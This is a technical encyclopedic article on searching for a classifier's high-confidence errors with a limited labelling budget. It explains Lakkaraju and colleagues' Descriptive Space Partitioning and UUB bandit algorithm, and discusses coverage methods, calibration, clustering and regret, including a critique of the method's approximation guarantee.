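# Bandit and coverage-based search for a classifier's confident errors

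## The problem of finding confident errors with few labels

Bandit search and coverage-based search are two ways to find inputs that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong while reporting high confidence. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or product reviews, into classes. It usually also returns a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the class is right. People have to check the answers and can check only a small part of them, so the search methods choose which inputs to check. Bandit methods split the inputs into groups and draw more often from groups where errors have turned up. Coverage methods favour errors that represent many other inputs. Researchers developed both in the late 2010s, on text and image classifiers that are tiny by present standards.

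The standard example of a confident error comes from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016). Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier is trained on photographs in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier can learn to rely on colour alone, even though the photographs also show noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

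A blurred photograph might also get the wrong label, but with a confidence of about 0.55. Researchers call that a "known unknown", because the low confidence shows that the input is doubtful. The white dog is an "unknown unknown", or confident error, because nothing in the output marks it as doubtful. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost applied the phrase "unknown unknown" to classifiers in *Beat the Machine* (2011), quoting Donald Rumsfeld. They paid people to find web pages on which a classifier was confidently wrong.

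Confident errors tend to slip through because organisations have people check only the predictions a model is unsure about. Google Research's 2021 blog post *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes this as the usual arrangement, giving the example of a photo that a person checks only if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat. In medical imaging, low-confidence images likewise go to a physician, and Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, warns that skipping the review of a confident but wrong prediction can be disastrous. More generally, decision makers are likely to use the confidence score to judge how far to trust a prediction (Vandenhof and Law, 2019, *Contradict the Machine*).

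### The search problem

Most of the algorithmic work uses a formulation that Lakkaraju and colleagues set down. The classifier M is a black box. The searcher can feed it an input x and read off a label M(x) and a confidence s(x), but has no access to its inner workings or its training data, which is the position of a hospital or a court that buys a model from a vendor. The searcher names a critical class c, the predicted class for which false positives are costly, and a confidence threshold τ. From a set D of unlabelled test inputs, the search then keeps

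X = { x in D : M(x) = c and s(x) > τ }.

This set X is the candidate pool, and every input in it that does not belong to class c is a confident error. If "cat" is the critical class, the pool holds every input the classifier confidently labels a cat, and any dogs in it are confident errors.

The search gets true labels from an oracle, in practice a person such as a crowd worker or a physician. It submits one input at a time and can use all the labels received so far to choose the next. It stops after B queries, where B is the query budget, and aims to maximize the value of the errors found by then. Lakkaraju and colleagues give one point for each confident error and subtract a penalty for the labelling effort. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, kept the formulation but scored the found errors as a set, so that a near-duplicate adds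 little.

The oracle in this formulation is always correct. Because real labellers make mistakes, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest asking several crowd workers about the same input, which would use more of the budget.

The early papers mostly set τ at 0.65, but their query budgets varied far more. Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed queries on 20% of the pool, whereas Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, allowed 50 queries in a pool of 2,000, or 2.5%.

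### Confidence and calibration

A threshold of 0.65 is a low bar. With two classes the winning class always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so 0.65 excludes only the closest calls. Whether an error at 0.7 should surprise anyone depends on how well the confidences match the facts. A model is calibrated if its predictions at confidence p are right a share p of the time. In symbols, with Y for the true label, Ŷ for the predicted label and P̂ for the confidence,

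P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

A calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the predictions it makes at 70% confidence and 20% of those it makes at 80%. So even a calibrated model makes confident errors, many of them just above the confidence threshold. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, thought a search should look for overconfidence instead, which they defined as the difference between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy.

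Penso notes that neural networks are more overconfident than earlier classifiers, even though they are more accurate. Language models also tend to be overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. On the hardest version of one task, their stated confidence was 34.2% where the true probability was 9.6%, while on some easy question sets most of the models were underconfident.

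A calibrated classifier can still mislabel every white dog as a cat. Suppose it labels 1,000 images "cat" at 90% confidence, and 900 of them are cats. The classifier is calibrated at that level, but the other 100 images could be all the white dogs in the pool. Calibration is an average over all inputs with the same confidence, so the errors can be concentrated in one group without changing that average.

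Temperature scaling, a widely used repair, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number fitted to held-out labelled data. With two classes, this doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so a white dog and a white cat with equal confidence before scaling still have equal confidence after it. If the held-out photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, they contain no white dogs, so the fit cannot account for them.

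### Active learning and most-uncertain search

Active learning is the nearest established technique. It also sends selected inputs to an oracle, but it uses the labels to train the model. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes its aim as reaching greater accuracy with fewer labelled training examples by letting the learning algorithm choose its data. A common rule is to query the inputs on which the current model is least certain, since these lie near the boundary between the classes and their labels help to locate it.

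Someone vetting a finished model from outside cannot retrain it and wants to know where it fails. Attenberg and colleagues complained that, for this purpose, uncertainty rules "look exactly where we don't want to look". Bansal and Weld also distinguish finding a classifier's errors from improving it, and they think active learning is probably the better tool for a user who wants to improve the classifier directly.

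The uncertainty rule is still useful as a baseline. Most-uncertain search ranks the candidate pool by confidence and queries from the lowest upward, starting just above τ. It needs no groups of similar inputs and no memory of earlier answers, but it is harder to beat than its simplicity suggests. On a calibrated classifier with τ at 0.65, about 35% of its first queries find an error, compared with 5% for inputs at a confidence of 0.95. In a comparison that also included random sampling, Bennette and colleagues found that most-uncertain search and the method of Bansal and Weld found the most errors. However, those errors are mostly predictable from the confidence scores. A white dog misclassified at a confidence of 0.97 is so late in the ranking that a search with a small budget never queries it.

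### What random sampling finds

The simplest method is to draw B inputs from the pool at random. If a share e of the pool consists of confident errors, random sampling finds B × e of them on average. With 100 queries and an error rate of 10%, that means ten errors, give or take about three. Random sampling also gives an unbiased estimate of e, because the queried inputs represent the pool. A targeted search loses this advantage because it draws from regions where errors are suspected, so the error rate among its queries is normally higher than the rate in the pool.

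Random sampling does badly on small groups. Suppose that one region, meaning a group of similar inputs, makes up 0.5% of a large pool. The probability that 100 random queries all miss it is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the chance of sampling the region at least once is about 39%. If half of the region's inputs are confident errors, the chance of finding at least one of those errors is 22%. A single error also looks like an accident, and the chance that two or more of the 100 queries land in the region is only 9%. A 95% chance of sampling the region at least once would require about 600 queries.

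Confident errors are much harder to find when one class is rare. Attenberg and colleagues describe a firm that screens web pages for hate speech, which appears on fewer than 0.1% of pages. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of pages of each kind. A reviewer who samples pages at random would then find about one hate page labeled "harmless" in every 20,000 pages (0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005), along with around 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech. Sampling only pages that the classifier labeled "harmless" removes those false alarms but barely raises the rate of misses, to about one in 19,000.

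The same limit applies to work on AI agents. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use "unknown unknowns" more broadly, to mean kinds of failure that testing has not yet found, whatever the system's confidence. They bound the missing mass, which is the probability that the next randomly drawn session contains a failure of a new kind. They sorted the failures in a dataset of real coding sessions into 538 kinds. On this dataset, their procedure needed an average of 3,045 random sessions to certify a missing mass below 10%. They studied random sampling and did not compare it with targeted search.

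Among the early search papers, Lakkaraju et al. and Bennette et al. included random sampling as a baseline. Bansal and Weld used most-uncertain search as their simple baseline instead, as did Maurer and Bennette, so their results do not directly show how much a method gains over chance. The size of the budget also limits how large that gain can be. With queries on 20% of the pool, random sampling finds a fifth of the errors on average, so no method can find more than five times as many.

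### Representations and the four shared datasets

To beat random sampling, a search has to use each error it finds to infer where others are likely to be. This only works if errors cluster and the search can measure how similar inputs are. It measures similarity using a set of numerical features, called the representation, which can differ from the one the classifier uses. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the search the same features as the classifier, which were the words in a text or the patches of similar pixels in an image. Bansal and Weld assumed less access to the classifier. Their image classifier was a small convolutional network, which derives its own features from the photographs, while their search compared raw pixel values after compressing them to fewer dimensions.

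The early studies share four datasets. Each has a known gap between the training data and the test data, so the classifier is sure to make confident errors. In three, the experimenters created the gap by deleting training examples. In the Amazon data, the training and test sets cover different subjects. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the following versions.

| Data | Critical class | Gap in the training data |
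|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from movie reviews, positive or negative | positive | random subgroups of negative sentences are missing |
| 10,000 sentences about movies, subjective or objective | objective | subgroups of sentences are missing, by the same procedure |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews, positive or negative | positive | training reviews cover electronics, test reviews cover books |
| 25,000 images of cats and dogs | cat | all dogs are black and no cats are |

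A classifier that was not trained on a certain kind of negative sentence may well label such a sentence positive. If it does so with high confidence, the sentence enters the candidate pool.

Lakkaraju and colleagues did not release their code or data, so Bansal and Weld rebuilt all four datasets from the published description. For the two sets of sentences, they trained a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a chain of yes-or-no tests. They randomly picked an end point of the tree where most examples were negative and deleted every training example that reached it. The deleted sentences thus shared certain words or lacked the same ones. For the images, they asked crowd workers to rate how black each animal was from 1 to 5, and counted only the 5s as black. Agreement on a sample of 100 was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then removed the black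 cats from the training set and kept the dogs.

That is a different bias from the original one. In the data of Lakkaraju and colleagues, colour determines the class. The rebuilt set keeps dogs of every colour, so black fur indicates a dog but light fur occurs in both classes. Bansal and Weld also reversed the example by making "dog" the critical class, so they search for black cats that the classifier labels as dogs. Image results from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even though both start from the same 25,000 photographs.

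Bennette and colleagues used the rebuilt images, with black cats missing from the training set, but searched with "cat" as the critical class. The errors in their pool are dogs that the classifier labeled "cat". Many have light fur or appear against a light background, apparently because the classifier was trained only on lighter cats. The pool excludes black cats labeled "dog", which are the errors that the missing photographs cause most directly.

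## Dividing the inputs into regions

A search can beat random sampling only if it uses each answer from the oracle to update its estimate of the error rate among similar inputs. Suppose 5% of the inputs in the candidate pool are confident errors, and the first query finds a white dog labelled "cat". A search that treats every input separately still estimates a 5% chance of an error on the next query. But if the search has grouped 60 white animals into one region, and three of the first four queries there find errors, that is good reason to query the region more.

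Lakkaraju and colleagues divide the pool into regions before the first query and keep them fixed afterwards. They reason that if two inputs share feature values and received the same class with comparable confidence, the classifier probably used similar logic for both, so if one is an error, the other is likely to be one too. Confidence helps separate inputs with similar features. If two sentences contain almost the same words but the classifier's confidence is 70% for one and 98% for the other, it may have relied on the words that differ.

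The searcher cannot see which features the classifier uses, so the classifier can be right about one input and wrong about a similar one. Each region therefore has an unknown error concentration, the share of its inputs that are confident errors, which the searcher has to estimate from the oracle's answers.

### Descriptive Space Partitioning

Lakkaraju and colleagues form regions with Descriptive Space Partitioning (DSP). DSP starts from a large set of candidate patterns, each a list of conditions on feature values, such as "contains *charming* and does not contain *dull*". A pattern covers every input that meets all its conditions. A frequent-pattern mining algorithm such as Apriori generates the patterns by finding combinations of feature values that occur in many inputs. Apriori extends only combinations that are already frequent, since adding a condition can never make a combination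 more common.

DSP then computes five quantities for each pattern q. The centroid of a pattern is the average feature vector of the inputs it covers.

- g₁ is the sum of the distances from the covered inputs to the pattern's own centroid.
- g₂ is the sum of the distances from the covered inputs to the centroids of all the other candidate patterns.
- g₃ is the counterpart of g₁ for confidence: the distances from the inputs' confidences to the pattern's mean confidence.
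- g₄ is the counterpart of g₂ for confidence, using the mean confidences of all the other candidates.
- g₅ is the number of conditions in the pattern.

These combine into a weight, in which λ₁ to λ₅ set the importance of each term:

g(q) = λ₁g₁(q) − λ₂g₂(q) + λ₃g₃(q) − λ₄g₄(q) + λ₅g₅(q)

A low weight means that the covered inputs resemble each other, lie far from the other patterns and have a short description. DSP looks for a set of patterns that covers every input in the pool at least once and has the lowest total weight. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, so DSP uses a greedy rule:

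1. For each remaining pattern, count the inputs that it covers and no chosen pattern covers yet, and divide that number by the pattern's weight.
2. Choose the pattern with the highest ratio.
3. Repeat until the chosen patterns cover the whole pool.

Chosen patterns can overlap. An input that fits several goes to the one with the nearest centroid, so that each input is in exactly one region.

Each region's pattern serves as its description and can show a person what kind of input the classifier gets wrong. From the pixel patches in the descriptions, Lakkaraju and colleagues identified three of the regions in the cat and dog photographs as white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. With "cat" as the critical class, the errors should be in the two dog regions.

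### Negative weights and the ln N guarantee

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the greedy rule is a ln N approximation, where N is the number of inputs in the pool, so its total weight would be at most about ln N times the lowest possible one. They take this guarantee from weighted set cover, a standard problem that they say is identical to their own. But an important difference is that weighted set cover requires every weight to be zero or more (Young, 2008, *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*), whereas DSP subtracts two of the five terms in its weights.

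The proof that Young gives shows why the sign matters. Take a set in the best possible cover, with weight w and k elements. At the moment when the greedy rule is about to cover one of these elements, at least i of them are still uncovered, where i counts down from k to 1. Choosing this set would then cost at most w/i per newly covered element. The greedy rule takes the cheapest option available, so it pays no more than that. Over the whole set, it pays at most

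w × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

and the sum in brackets is roughly ln k. Adding up these amounts over all the sets in the best cover gives the guarantee.

The step "at most w/i" fails if w is negative. A set with weight −12 has a weight per uncovered element of −2 when six elements are uncovered and −4 when three are, so it looks better as it becomes less useful. The guarantee also stops making sense. If the lowest possible total is −100, three times that is −300, which no cover can reach.

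Negative weights are hard to avoid in DSP because g₂ sums the distances to every other candidate pattern. With 1,001 candidates, each covered input contributes one distance to g₁ and 1,000 distances to g₂. Suppose the average distance is 1 to an input's own centroid and 2 to the others. Each input then adds 1 to g₁ and 2,000 to g₂, so the feature terms alone give a positive weight only if λ₂ is less than λ₁/2,000.

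The way Lakkaraju and colleagues set the λ values makes this worse. They set aside 5% of the inputs assigned to the critical class and searched for the λ values that gave the lowest total weight on those inputs. They mention no limits on the λ values. For any fixed set of patterns, raising λ₂ or λ₄ lowers the total, so without limits it has no minimum.

The table shows what the greedy ratio does with four invented patterns.

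| Pattern | Newly covered inputs | Weight | Ratio | Order of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 2 | first |
| B | 100 | −50 | −2 | last |
| C | 10 | −50 | −0.2 | third |
| D | 0 | −50 | 0 | second |

Patterns A and B cover the same number of new inputs and B has the lower weight, yet the rule picks A first and B last. It also picks D, which covers no new inputs, before B. Among patterns with the same negative weight, it picks the one that covers the fewest new inputs. UC Riverside's *Set Cover (unweighted version)* uses the same ratio of coverage to weight, but only for non-negative weights, where it works as intended.

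Even an exact solution would be of little use. Every pattern with a negative weight lowers the total, so the best "cover" would include all of them, however much they overlapped. Adding a constant to every weight, large enough to make them all positive, restores the guarantee, but for a different objective that includes a fixed penalty for each region.

Without the original code, outsiders cannot check whether negative weights occurred in Lakkaraju and colleagues' runs. The tests below measured the regions DSP produced, so their results do not depend on the guarantee.

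Vandenhof and Law obtained readable regions without solving a covering problem. They adapted an algorithm for growing decision trees to produce short rules that separate confident predictions of the critical class from all other predictions. A rule might be "contains *best* and does not contain *bad*". The rules do not overlap, so no ties arise. Crowd workers saw a rule and tried to write an example that fitted it but belonged to another class. Showing the rule greatly improved the results on two of three datasets. The exception was a set of movie reviews, for which the rules had a precision of only 60.7%. Vandenhof and Law did not include random sampling from the pool as a baseline.

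### k-means on confidence and features

A simpler way to form regions is k-means clustering, which divides inputs into k groups around k centres. It assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimize the sum of squared errors,

SSE = Σₓ (distance from x to its nearest centre)².

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried k-means on the features alone, on the confidences alone, and on the confidences first and then the features. Bansal and Weld used the last version in their experiments. Its first pass sorts the inputs into confidence bands, for example 0.65 to 0.75, and its second separates inputs with different features. Confidence gets its own pass because it would barely affect the distances if it were one more number beside hundreds of features. However, this division can split one kind of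 error across several bands. If white dogs receive confidences from 0.7 to 0.95, the search has to discover them separately in each band.

K-means requires the user to choose k. Bansal and Weld used the elbow method, which involves plotting the SSE against k and looking for a bend where adding clusters stops reducing the SSE much. Schubert (2022) argues against this method in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*. The SSE falls as k grows even when the data have no clusters, and the plots look much the same for clustered data, uniform data and a single bell-shaped cloud. The position of the bend can also depend on the scale of the axes and the range of k plotted.

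Schubert tested several formal versions of the elbow method on artificial data. With three clusters, all of them found the right number as long as the range of k was small. With 25 clusters, all of them failed. A popular version called Kneedle chose 8 clusters when k could go up to 50, and 10 when it could go up to 100. The variance ratio criterion, which dates from the 1970s, chose 25 both times. It compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them:

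VRC = [(SSE₁ − SSEₖ) / (k − 1)] / [SSEₖ / (n − k)]

Here SSE₁ is the error with a single cluster and n is the number of inputs. The criterion picks a number of clusters even for uniform data, so a user also has to look at the scores.

Choosing a better number of clusters does not necessarily help to find errors, because all these criteria measure only how the inputs are arranged. In the photographs, the clearest clusters might correspond to indoor and outdoor backgrounds, with the white dogs spread over both.

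A related problem arises in finding error slices, which are groups of inputs on which a model does badly. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), early methods that clustered failures by their embeddings, the numerical features a neural network produces, often gave incoherent groups that were hard to interpret. More recent methods first tag inputs with attributes and then group them by tag. DSP's patterns were an early version of this, with the classifier's own features as tags.

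### Entropy of errors across regions

If every region has the same error concentration, a search gains nothing by choosing between regions. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore measured how unevenly a division spreads the errors, using entropy. If region p contains U_p of the U errors in the pool, the entropy is

H = −Σ_p (U_p/U) × log₂(U_p/U),

where regions without errors add nothing. Low entropy means that a few regions contain most of the errors.

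If 40 errors are split evenly among four regions, each region's share is 1/4 and H = 4 × (1/4 × 2) = 2 bits, the maximum for four regions. If one region has 37 errors and the other three have one each, the large share contributes 0.10 bits and each small one 0.13, so H is about 0.50 bits.

Entropy doesn't account for the sizes of the regions, so it can be misleading. If a pool of 1,000 inputs is divided into one region of 970 and three regions of 10, and exactly 10% of the inputs in each region are errors, the regions contain 97, 1, 1 and 1 errors. The entropy is only 0.24 bits, even though the division is useless for a search. Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each division with one that had the same number and sizes of regions but assigned the inputs to them at random.

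In these tests, presented at a conference in 2017, the entropy of DSP's regions was about 32 to 37% lower than that of the random division on all four datasets. For example, if the random division had an entropy of 4 bits, equivalent to errors spread evenly over 16 regions, a 35% reduction would give 2.6 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about six. The tests involved no queries, so the baseline was the random division instead of random sampling.

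The task may have been easier because the classifier in the main results is a decision tree, which gives the same label and confidence to all inputs that meet the same chain of conditions. DSP's patterns are also lists of conditions on the same features, so a pattern can match a branch of the tree exactly, whereas a neural network working from raw pixels has no branches to match.

The k-means divisions also had lower entropy than their random counterparts. DSP had lower entropy than all three k-means divisions on every dataset, and k-means did much worse with only features or only confidence than with both. But Lakkaraju and colleagues do not say how many regions each method produced, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The maximum entropy for K regions is log₂ K, so it rises from 2 bits with four regions to 6 bits with 64. Merging two regions never raises the entropy, and putting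 the whole pool in one region reduces it to zero.

A division with higher entropy can be better. Suppose a pool of 640 inputs contains 40 errors. Dividing it into four regions of 160 inputs, with 10 errors each, gives an entropy of 2 bits, and every region has the pool's average error concentration of 6.25%. Dividing it instead into 64 regions of 10 inputs, with five errors in each of eight regions and none in the rest, raises the entropy to 3 bits, but a search can now find regions where half the inputs are errors. A fairer comparison would give each method's reduction relative to its own random division, but Lakkaraju and colleagues report that figure only for DSP.

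Entropy also cannot be used to choose a division for a new classifier, because computing it requires the true label of every input in the pool.

### How many regions

Errors are mixed with many correct predictions if there are too few regions, but with too many, the budget runs out before the search can identify which ones are worth querying. The algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues first queries every region once, so with K regions it uses K queries before it can favour any of them.

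Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs contains 40 white dogs, which are the only errors, and the budget is 100 queries. Assume that an ideal division keeps the white dogs together as far as the region size allows, and that the search identifies the best region right after the first round.

| Regions | Inputs per region | Highest error concentration | Errors found with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4% | 4 |
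| 5 | 200 | 20% | 19 |
| 25 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 100% | 4 |

One region gives the same result as random sampling. So do 100 regions, because the first round uses the whole budget. With five regions, a real search would also do worse than the table shows, since the first query in the best region finds no error 80% of the time. A few more queries in each region give much more information about it. In a region where half the inputs are errors, one query finds no error half the time, but five queries all fail only about 3% of the time.

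The right number of regions therefore depends on the budget. Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed queries on 20% of the pool, which is enough to sample many regions. Bennette and colleagues allowed 50 queries, so 25 regions would get an average of two each.

Carpentier and Munos (2012), in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples*, analysed a similar trade-off in estimating the average of a function from n noisy measurements. They divide the function's domain into K groups and measure more often where the values vary more. Finer groups lower the best achievable error, but the algorithm has to learn the variation within each one. In their bounds, the error from coarse groups shrinks as K^(−α/d)/n, where d is the number of dimensions and α describes how smooth the function is. The error from having to learn the variation grows as K^(1/3)/n^(4/3). The two balance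 when K is proportional to n^(d/(d+3α)). With d = 1 and α = 1 that is n^(1/4), so ten times as many measurements justify only about 1.8 times as many groups.

They also ran a simulation that estimated the price of a financial option with 200 and with 2,000 measurements. In both cases the error first fell and then rose as K increased, and the best K was higher with 2,000 measurements. The baseline spread its measurements evenly over the groups, which for K = 1 is plain random sampling. Their formula does not apply to a search for errors, because such a search does not need to estimate an average accurately.

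Later work has not settled on a rule for choosing the number of clusters. Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, use one cluster per class, which gives two for cats and dogs. They apply k-means to features from a pretrained neural network and first query the images whose cluster does not match the classifier's label. Two clusters are enough to find these mismatches, but they cannot separate different kinds of error.

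Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tune the number of groups in *CB-SLICE*. Their classifier predicts concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin", and then predicts the class from those concepts. They cluster its errors by the predicted concepts and rank the clusters for human review, with a penalty for very small ones. The method starts from errors in a labelled validation set, so it does not have to limit its queries as a search does.

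Other methods don't use a fixed division. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, ask an annotator whether selected examples belong to a group, then train a classifier on the answers to find the group's other members. Maurer and Bennette fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability of an error from an input's features and confidence. This avoids choosing a number of regions, and each answer changes the estimates across the whole pool. But the predicted probability can only rise or only fall along any one feature, so the model, unlike a region of the right size, cannot represent a small pocket of errors surrounded by correct predictions.

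## Sharing queries among regions with a bandit

After dividing the candidate pool into regions, the search has to choose one before each query. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown payout rates, and each pull of an arm pays something and reveals a little about that machine. In the search for confident errors, each region is an arm, each query is a pull, and finding an error is the reward.

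### Exploring, exploiting and regret

Bandit theory studies how to balance exploration (gathering new knowledge) against exploitation (using existing knowledge). Suppose region A has produced 4 errors in 10 queries and region B none in 2. Region A looks better, but two misses are weak evidence against B. Even if 40% of B's inputs were errors, two random queries would both miss 36% of the time.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, handles this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each region's average reward. In the standard version, UCB1, the score of a region with n queries out of t in total is

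average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

and the next query goes to the region with the highest score. After the 12 queries above, A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the search queries B. If B keeps missing, it gets three more queries before the search returns to A.

With a small budget, this bonus leads to a lot of exploration. Suppose a pool has 20 regions of 100 inputs each, and the error rate is 50% in one region and 5% in each of the others. UCB1 keeps all the regions' scores roughly equal, so after 100 queries it has made about 10 in the good region and nearly 5 in each of the rest. It finds about 10 errors, compared with about 7 for random sampling. A searcher who knew the good region from the start would find 50.

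The usual measure of performance is cumulative regret, the total reward of an ideal policy minus the total reward of the policy under test. In this example, the regret is about 40 for UCB1 and 43 for random sampling. Lakkaraju and colleagues define the ideal policy as one that always queries the region with the highest expected reward, so it moves to another region when it has used up the best one.

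### The UUB algorithm

Lakkaraju and colleagues named their algorithm Bandit for Unknown Unknowns (UUB). The reward for querying an input x is

u(x) = [1 if x is a confident error, otherwise 0] − γ × cost(x),

where the cost lies between 0 and 1 and γ, which they set to 0.2, is the weight of the cost. Every image has a cost of 1, so an error earns 0.8 and a correct prediction loses 0.2. The cost lowers the average of every image region by the same amount and cannot affect the choice between them. For text, the cost rises with length, from 0 for the shortest text in the dataset to 1 for the longest. An error then earns between 0.8 and 1, and a correct prediction between −0.2 and 0. The searcher learns the cost only when the oracle answers.

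UUB works as follows:

1. Draw one input at random from each region and ask the oracle for its label.
2. For each region, compute a discounted average of its rewards so far and add an uncertainty bonus.
3. Draw an input at random from the region with the highest sum, ask for its label and record the reward.
4. Remove that input from its region, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

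UUB differs from UCB1 mainly in that it discounts past rewards. Lakkaraju and colleagues considered UCB1 unsuitable because it assumes that an arm's expected reward stays the same, whereas each query removes an input and so changes the concentration of errors among those left. They started from discounted UCB, an existing rule for rewards that change over time, which multiplies the weight of every past reward by a fixed factor at each step. UUB replaces the fixed factor with a weight that depends on how much of the region is left, so the user doesn't have to choose a factor.

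If a region began with S inputs and the search has drawn d of them, the weight of the j-th draw is

w_j = (S − d) / (S − j).

The numerator is the number of inputs left in the region now, and the denominator is the number left just after the j-th draw. The latest draw always has weight 1, and older draws lose weight only when the search draws from the same region again. After 10 draws, the first draw has a weight of 40/49 (0.82) in a region that started with 50 inputs, but 2/11 (0.18) in a region that started with 12.

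The paper's verbal definition inverts this ratio, dividing the number of inputs left at the earlier time by the number left now. That would give the oldest draws the most weight, with values above 1. The printed formula fits the stated aim of favouring recent observations.

The weights enter both parts of the score. If W is the sum of a region's weights and V is the sum of W over all regions, then

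score = (w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) / W + √(2 ln V / W).

W replaces the number of queries in UCB1. After 10 draws, W is 9.0 in the region of 50, close to the actual number, but only 4.0 in the region of 12. It rises until the search has drawn about 63% of a region, then falls. In the region of 12, an eleventh draw lowers W from 4.0 to 3.0, so the uncertainty bonus grows even though the draw has added information about the region. UUB therefore tends to query small regions until they are empty. The printed algorithm also has no step for dropping an empty region, which any working version needs.

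### Whether the rewards drift

Random draws from a region do not, on average, lower the concentration of errors among its remaining inputs, even when the searcher knows how many errors the region contains and the case for discounting seems strong. Suppose 6 of a region's 12 inputs are errors. Half the time, the first draw finds an error and leaves 5 among 11 inputs, or 45%. The other half of the time, it misses and leaves 6 among 11, or 55%. Each find lowers the concentration, as the argument for discounting assumes, but each miss raises it, and the average of the two outcomes is 50%, the same as before the draw.

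A searcher does not know the number of errors, and this changes the effect of a find. An error found in a region is one error fewer to find, but it is also evidence that the region contained many. Suppose every number of errors from 0 to 12 seems equally likely at the start. The chance that the first draw is an error is then 1/2, and if it is, the chance for the second draw rises to 2/3. In general, after f errors in d draws, the chance that the next draw is an error is

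(f + 1) / (d + 2),

as long as the region is not empty. This is the plain frequency f/d, pulled slightly towards one half. The size of the region does not appear in it.

The order of the answers does not appear either. When the search draws at random, every ordering of the same finds and misses is equally likely, however many errors the region contains, a property called exchangeability. A searcher who expects few errors would start from a lower estimate but still need only the two counts.

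UUB's weights make its estimate depend on the order in which errors were found. Suppose the search has drawn 10 of a region's 12 inputs and 5 were errors. Leaving costs aside, UUB's discounted average is 28% if the five errors came first and 72% if they came last. The formula above gives 50% in both cases. Knowing the region's total number of errors would not justify the weights either. If the total were 6, one error would remain among the last two inputs, so the chance of drawing it next would be 50% whatever the order of the earlier draws.

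Discounting would make sense if the draws within a region followed some order, for example from the centre outwards, or if the vendor updated the classifier during the search. UUB draws at random from a fixed pool, and the classifier doesn't change, so recent answers are no more informative than old ones.

### Measured regret

In the experiments, however, the discounted rules did better than UCB1. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the four datasets described earlier, with a decision tree as the classifier in the main results and a budget of 20% of the pool. They averaged UUB's results over 100 runs.

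The first comparison gave all the bandit algorithms the same regions, made by Descriptive Space Partitioning. The baselines were:

- random choice of a region at each step;
- a greedy rule that always takes the region with the highest average so far, and ε-greedy, which does the same but sometimes picks a region at random;
- UCB1, and a variant for slowly changing rewards;
- a sliding-window rule that uses only recent rewards;
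- discounted UCB with factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

UUB had the lowest cumulative regret on the images and on the two sets of movie sentences. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with a factor of 0.5 did slightly better. UCB1 and its variant had higher regret than both UUB and discounted UCB.

The Amazon result is odd, because a factor of 0.5 leaves discounted UCB with almost no memory. The weights of all past rewards add up to about 2. A region whose only query was ten steps ago has a weight of about 1/1,000 and, by the printed formula, a bonus of about 38. If the query was nine steps ago, the bonus is about 27. Average rewards can differ by at most 1.2, too little to offset the difference in bonuses, so with more than a handful of regions the rule visits them in rotation. Either the code differed from the printed formula, or giving every region an almost equal share of the queries worked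 slightly better on these reviews than using UUB to learn where the errors were.

On the other three datasets, something other than drift must explain UUB's advantage over UCB1. It may be UUB's tendency to exhaust small regions, which would help if those regions happened to have high error rates. For the image dataset, Lakkaraju and colleagues plotted how often UUB queried three of the regions. It queried the white chihuahuas often at first and then stopped, because the region was small and had no inputs left. It also queried the brown dogs often, but queried the white cats less, and the classifier mostly got those right. But any rule that learns from the answers should favour the two dog regions over the cats, so the plot does not separate the effect of the discount from that of ordinary learning.

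A second comparison tested the complete method, regions and bandit together, against four simpler searches that use no regions:

- random sampling from the pool;
- most-uncertain search;
- querying the inputs with the greatest average distance from the training examples;
- querying the inputs with the greatest distance from their nearest training example.

Unlike the complete method, the last two need the training data. UUB had the lowest regret on all four datasets, including when compared with random sampling. An appendix repeats the test with a different classifier for each dataset: logistic regression for the images, a random forest for the subjectivity sentences, a support vector machine for the movie reviews and a neural network with five hidden layers for the Amazon reviews.

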